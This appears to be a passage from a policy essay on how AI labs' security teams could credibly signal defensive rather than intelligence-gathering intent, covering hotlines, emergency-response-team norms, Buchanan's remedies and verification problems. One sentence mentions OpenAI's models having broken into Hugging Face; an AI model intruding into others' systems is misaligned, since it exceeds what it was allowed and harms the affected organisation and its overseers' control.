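A lab could send a clearer version of this signal by reporting flaws in software used mainly in China. Knowing about these flaws helps little in defending American networks but a lot in breaking into Chinese ones, so a lab working for American spies would want to keep them secret. But Chinese companies have to pass reports of flaws in their products to their government within two days, and Chinese hackers might then exploit a flaw before customers elsewhere had installed the repair.

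A government gives up so little by setting up a hotline that any government would agree to one, so Beijing could not infer good intentions from Washington's willingness to do so. Hotlines are meant to help governments deal with a particular incident before it gets worse. CSET points to the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel built for nuclear emergencies to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

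The person who answers a hotline must also know the truth. In the week before OpenAI realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American official would have honestly denied knowing about any break-in. Labs could make later explanations more credible by publishing a short digital fingerprint of their test records every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records, but an investigator could later use it to confirm that the lab had not invented or altered them after the trouble began. It would not prove that the lab had included every test.

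### The norm on emergency response teams

Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, which warns about software flaws and helps victims of cyberattacks. The teams need to exchange technical details with foreign counterparts, which they can't do if those counterparts suspect them of spying. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not use these teams for malicious activity abroad or harm the systems of other states' teams. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to follow the group's recommendations. The recommendations are voluntary, and nobody inspects compliance.

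There seems to be no well-documented public case of a state using its national response team to attack another country. This is only mildly encouraging, because a state with other agencies for attacks has little reason to break the norm. The more likely abuse is that a team passes what it learns to spies. Researchers for the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that China's system for collecting software flaws supplied both the national response team and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. CISA, which runs the American team's work, published its September 2026 advisory on distillation together with the NSA. Neither arrangement clearly breaks the norm, but both give foreign teams a reason to share less.

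A response team's reputation can suffer even when no state is attacked, as an older American case shows. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the first emergency response team, uncovered the internet addresses of some users of the anonymity network Tor. The Defense Department had funded the research, and the FBI obtained the results by subpoena. Trust between countries has also weakened. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the international association of response teams suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

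The norm is nevertheless a good model for AI labs, because it separates jobs by organisation and does not require anyone to judge an intruder's intent. Governments could agree that a lab's security team should not collect intelligence for them or take part in intrusions, and that intelligence officers should not work under cover on one. A state that broke this rule would risk making its own labs' teams unwelcome abroad. The rule would be easier to keep than a ban on spying, because governments could still spy through their existing agencies. For the same reason, it would do more to protect the labs' reputation than to calm fears about those agencies.

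### Why Buchanan expects only partial relief

Buchanan believes that states can soften the cybersecurity dilemma but not escape it. He finds that the traditional remedies of arms control, defensive doctrines and unilateral restraint work badly in cyberspace. Inspectors can count missiles, but code has almost no physical presence, so, as Kello notes, an agreement to limit it is hard to verify. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, says that the secrecy around hacking tools also makes it harder for governments to settle doubts about each other's motives by talking. States have not yet settled what counts as normal behaviour either, so they disagree about which acts are restrained.

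His own remedies begin with better basic defences. These don't signal a state's intentions, since hostile states would improve theirs too, but they make it easier to tell when a rival is holding back. If Chinese defenders caught half of all intruders instead of a tenth, an American decision to stay out would lower the estimate in the example to 35 percent instead of 39. A state that wants credit for its restraint therefore benefits when its rival gets better at finding intruders. Few American officials would help China do that, since it would also make American spying harder.

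Buchanan also wants the most capable states to build trust in pairs, and one attempt has had mixed results. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. The American security firm FireEye, which could see many victims' networks, reported the next June that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen steeply, though the fall had begun more than a year before the agreement. By November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Outsiders could check the promise for a while because it concerned private companies that hired private investigators. Nobody outside the two governments can check a similar promise about intrusions into a military network.

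Finally, Buchanan advises states to announce in advance how they will respond to serious intrusions, though he sees no easy way out of the problem. Intruders would then know which systems to avoid if they didn't want to provoke a strong response, and the owner could treat an intrusion into those systems as deliberate. This would reduce accidents between states that want to avoid them, but it would not reveal why somebody had entered a less sensitive system.

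### Proving that something is not happening

A lab that wants to show its security is only protective has to prove a negative, that it runs no intelligence-gathering operations. Patell and Guest describe the same problem for promises about AI systems, where a rival must believe both that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Inspectors could watch a lab's security team all day and learn nothing about a contractor gathering intelligence in another city. Even many clean inspections therefore can't prove the claim, though a single discovered intrusion would disprove it.

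In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. They prefer this because they think verifying limits on AI would require intolerable access to military and commercial secrets. Companies might join to gain government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. Labs could apply the idea to security by keeping protective work on separate networks, with separate staff who never move to intelligence projects. This separation hinders a hostile lab more than an honest one, since a hostile lab wants its defenders and the government's hackers to work together. But a lab could still separate the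 two officially while letting them work together in secret.

CSET and the SL5 draft both recognise that openness also helps thieves. This is less of a problem here, because a rival mainly wants to know where a measure operates and who receives the results. A lab can state that all its monitoring software runs on its own machines without revealing what the software looks for. That statement would be of very little use to thieves, unlike a list of the software's alarms. If the rival asks for proof, the risk is greater, because an inspector who confirms where the software runs will probably see how it works.

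A lab's openness cannot constrain its government's intelligence agencies. American surveillance law can oblige a company to hand over foreign customers' data and forbid it to discuss the order, so a lab cannot truthfully promise that its records will never reach the NSA. It can delete records it no longer needs so that no agency can obtain them later, but outsiders would again have to trust that the records are gone. Chinese observers may not distinguish an American lab from its government in any case. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, years before anyone reported that Anthropic's engineers were working inside the NSA.

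A government's promises also hold only until its policy changes. In March 2026 the US government denied that it wanted companies to hack back. That denial may have been sincere, but a Chinese official who had relied on it would have had to reconsider by August.
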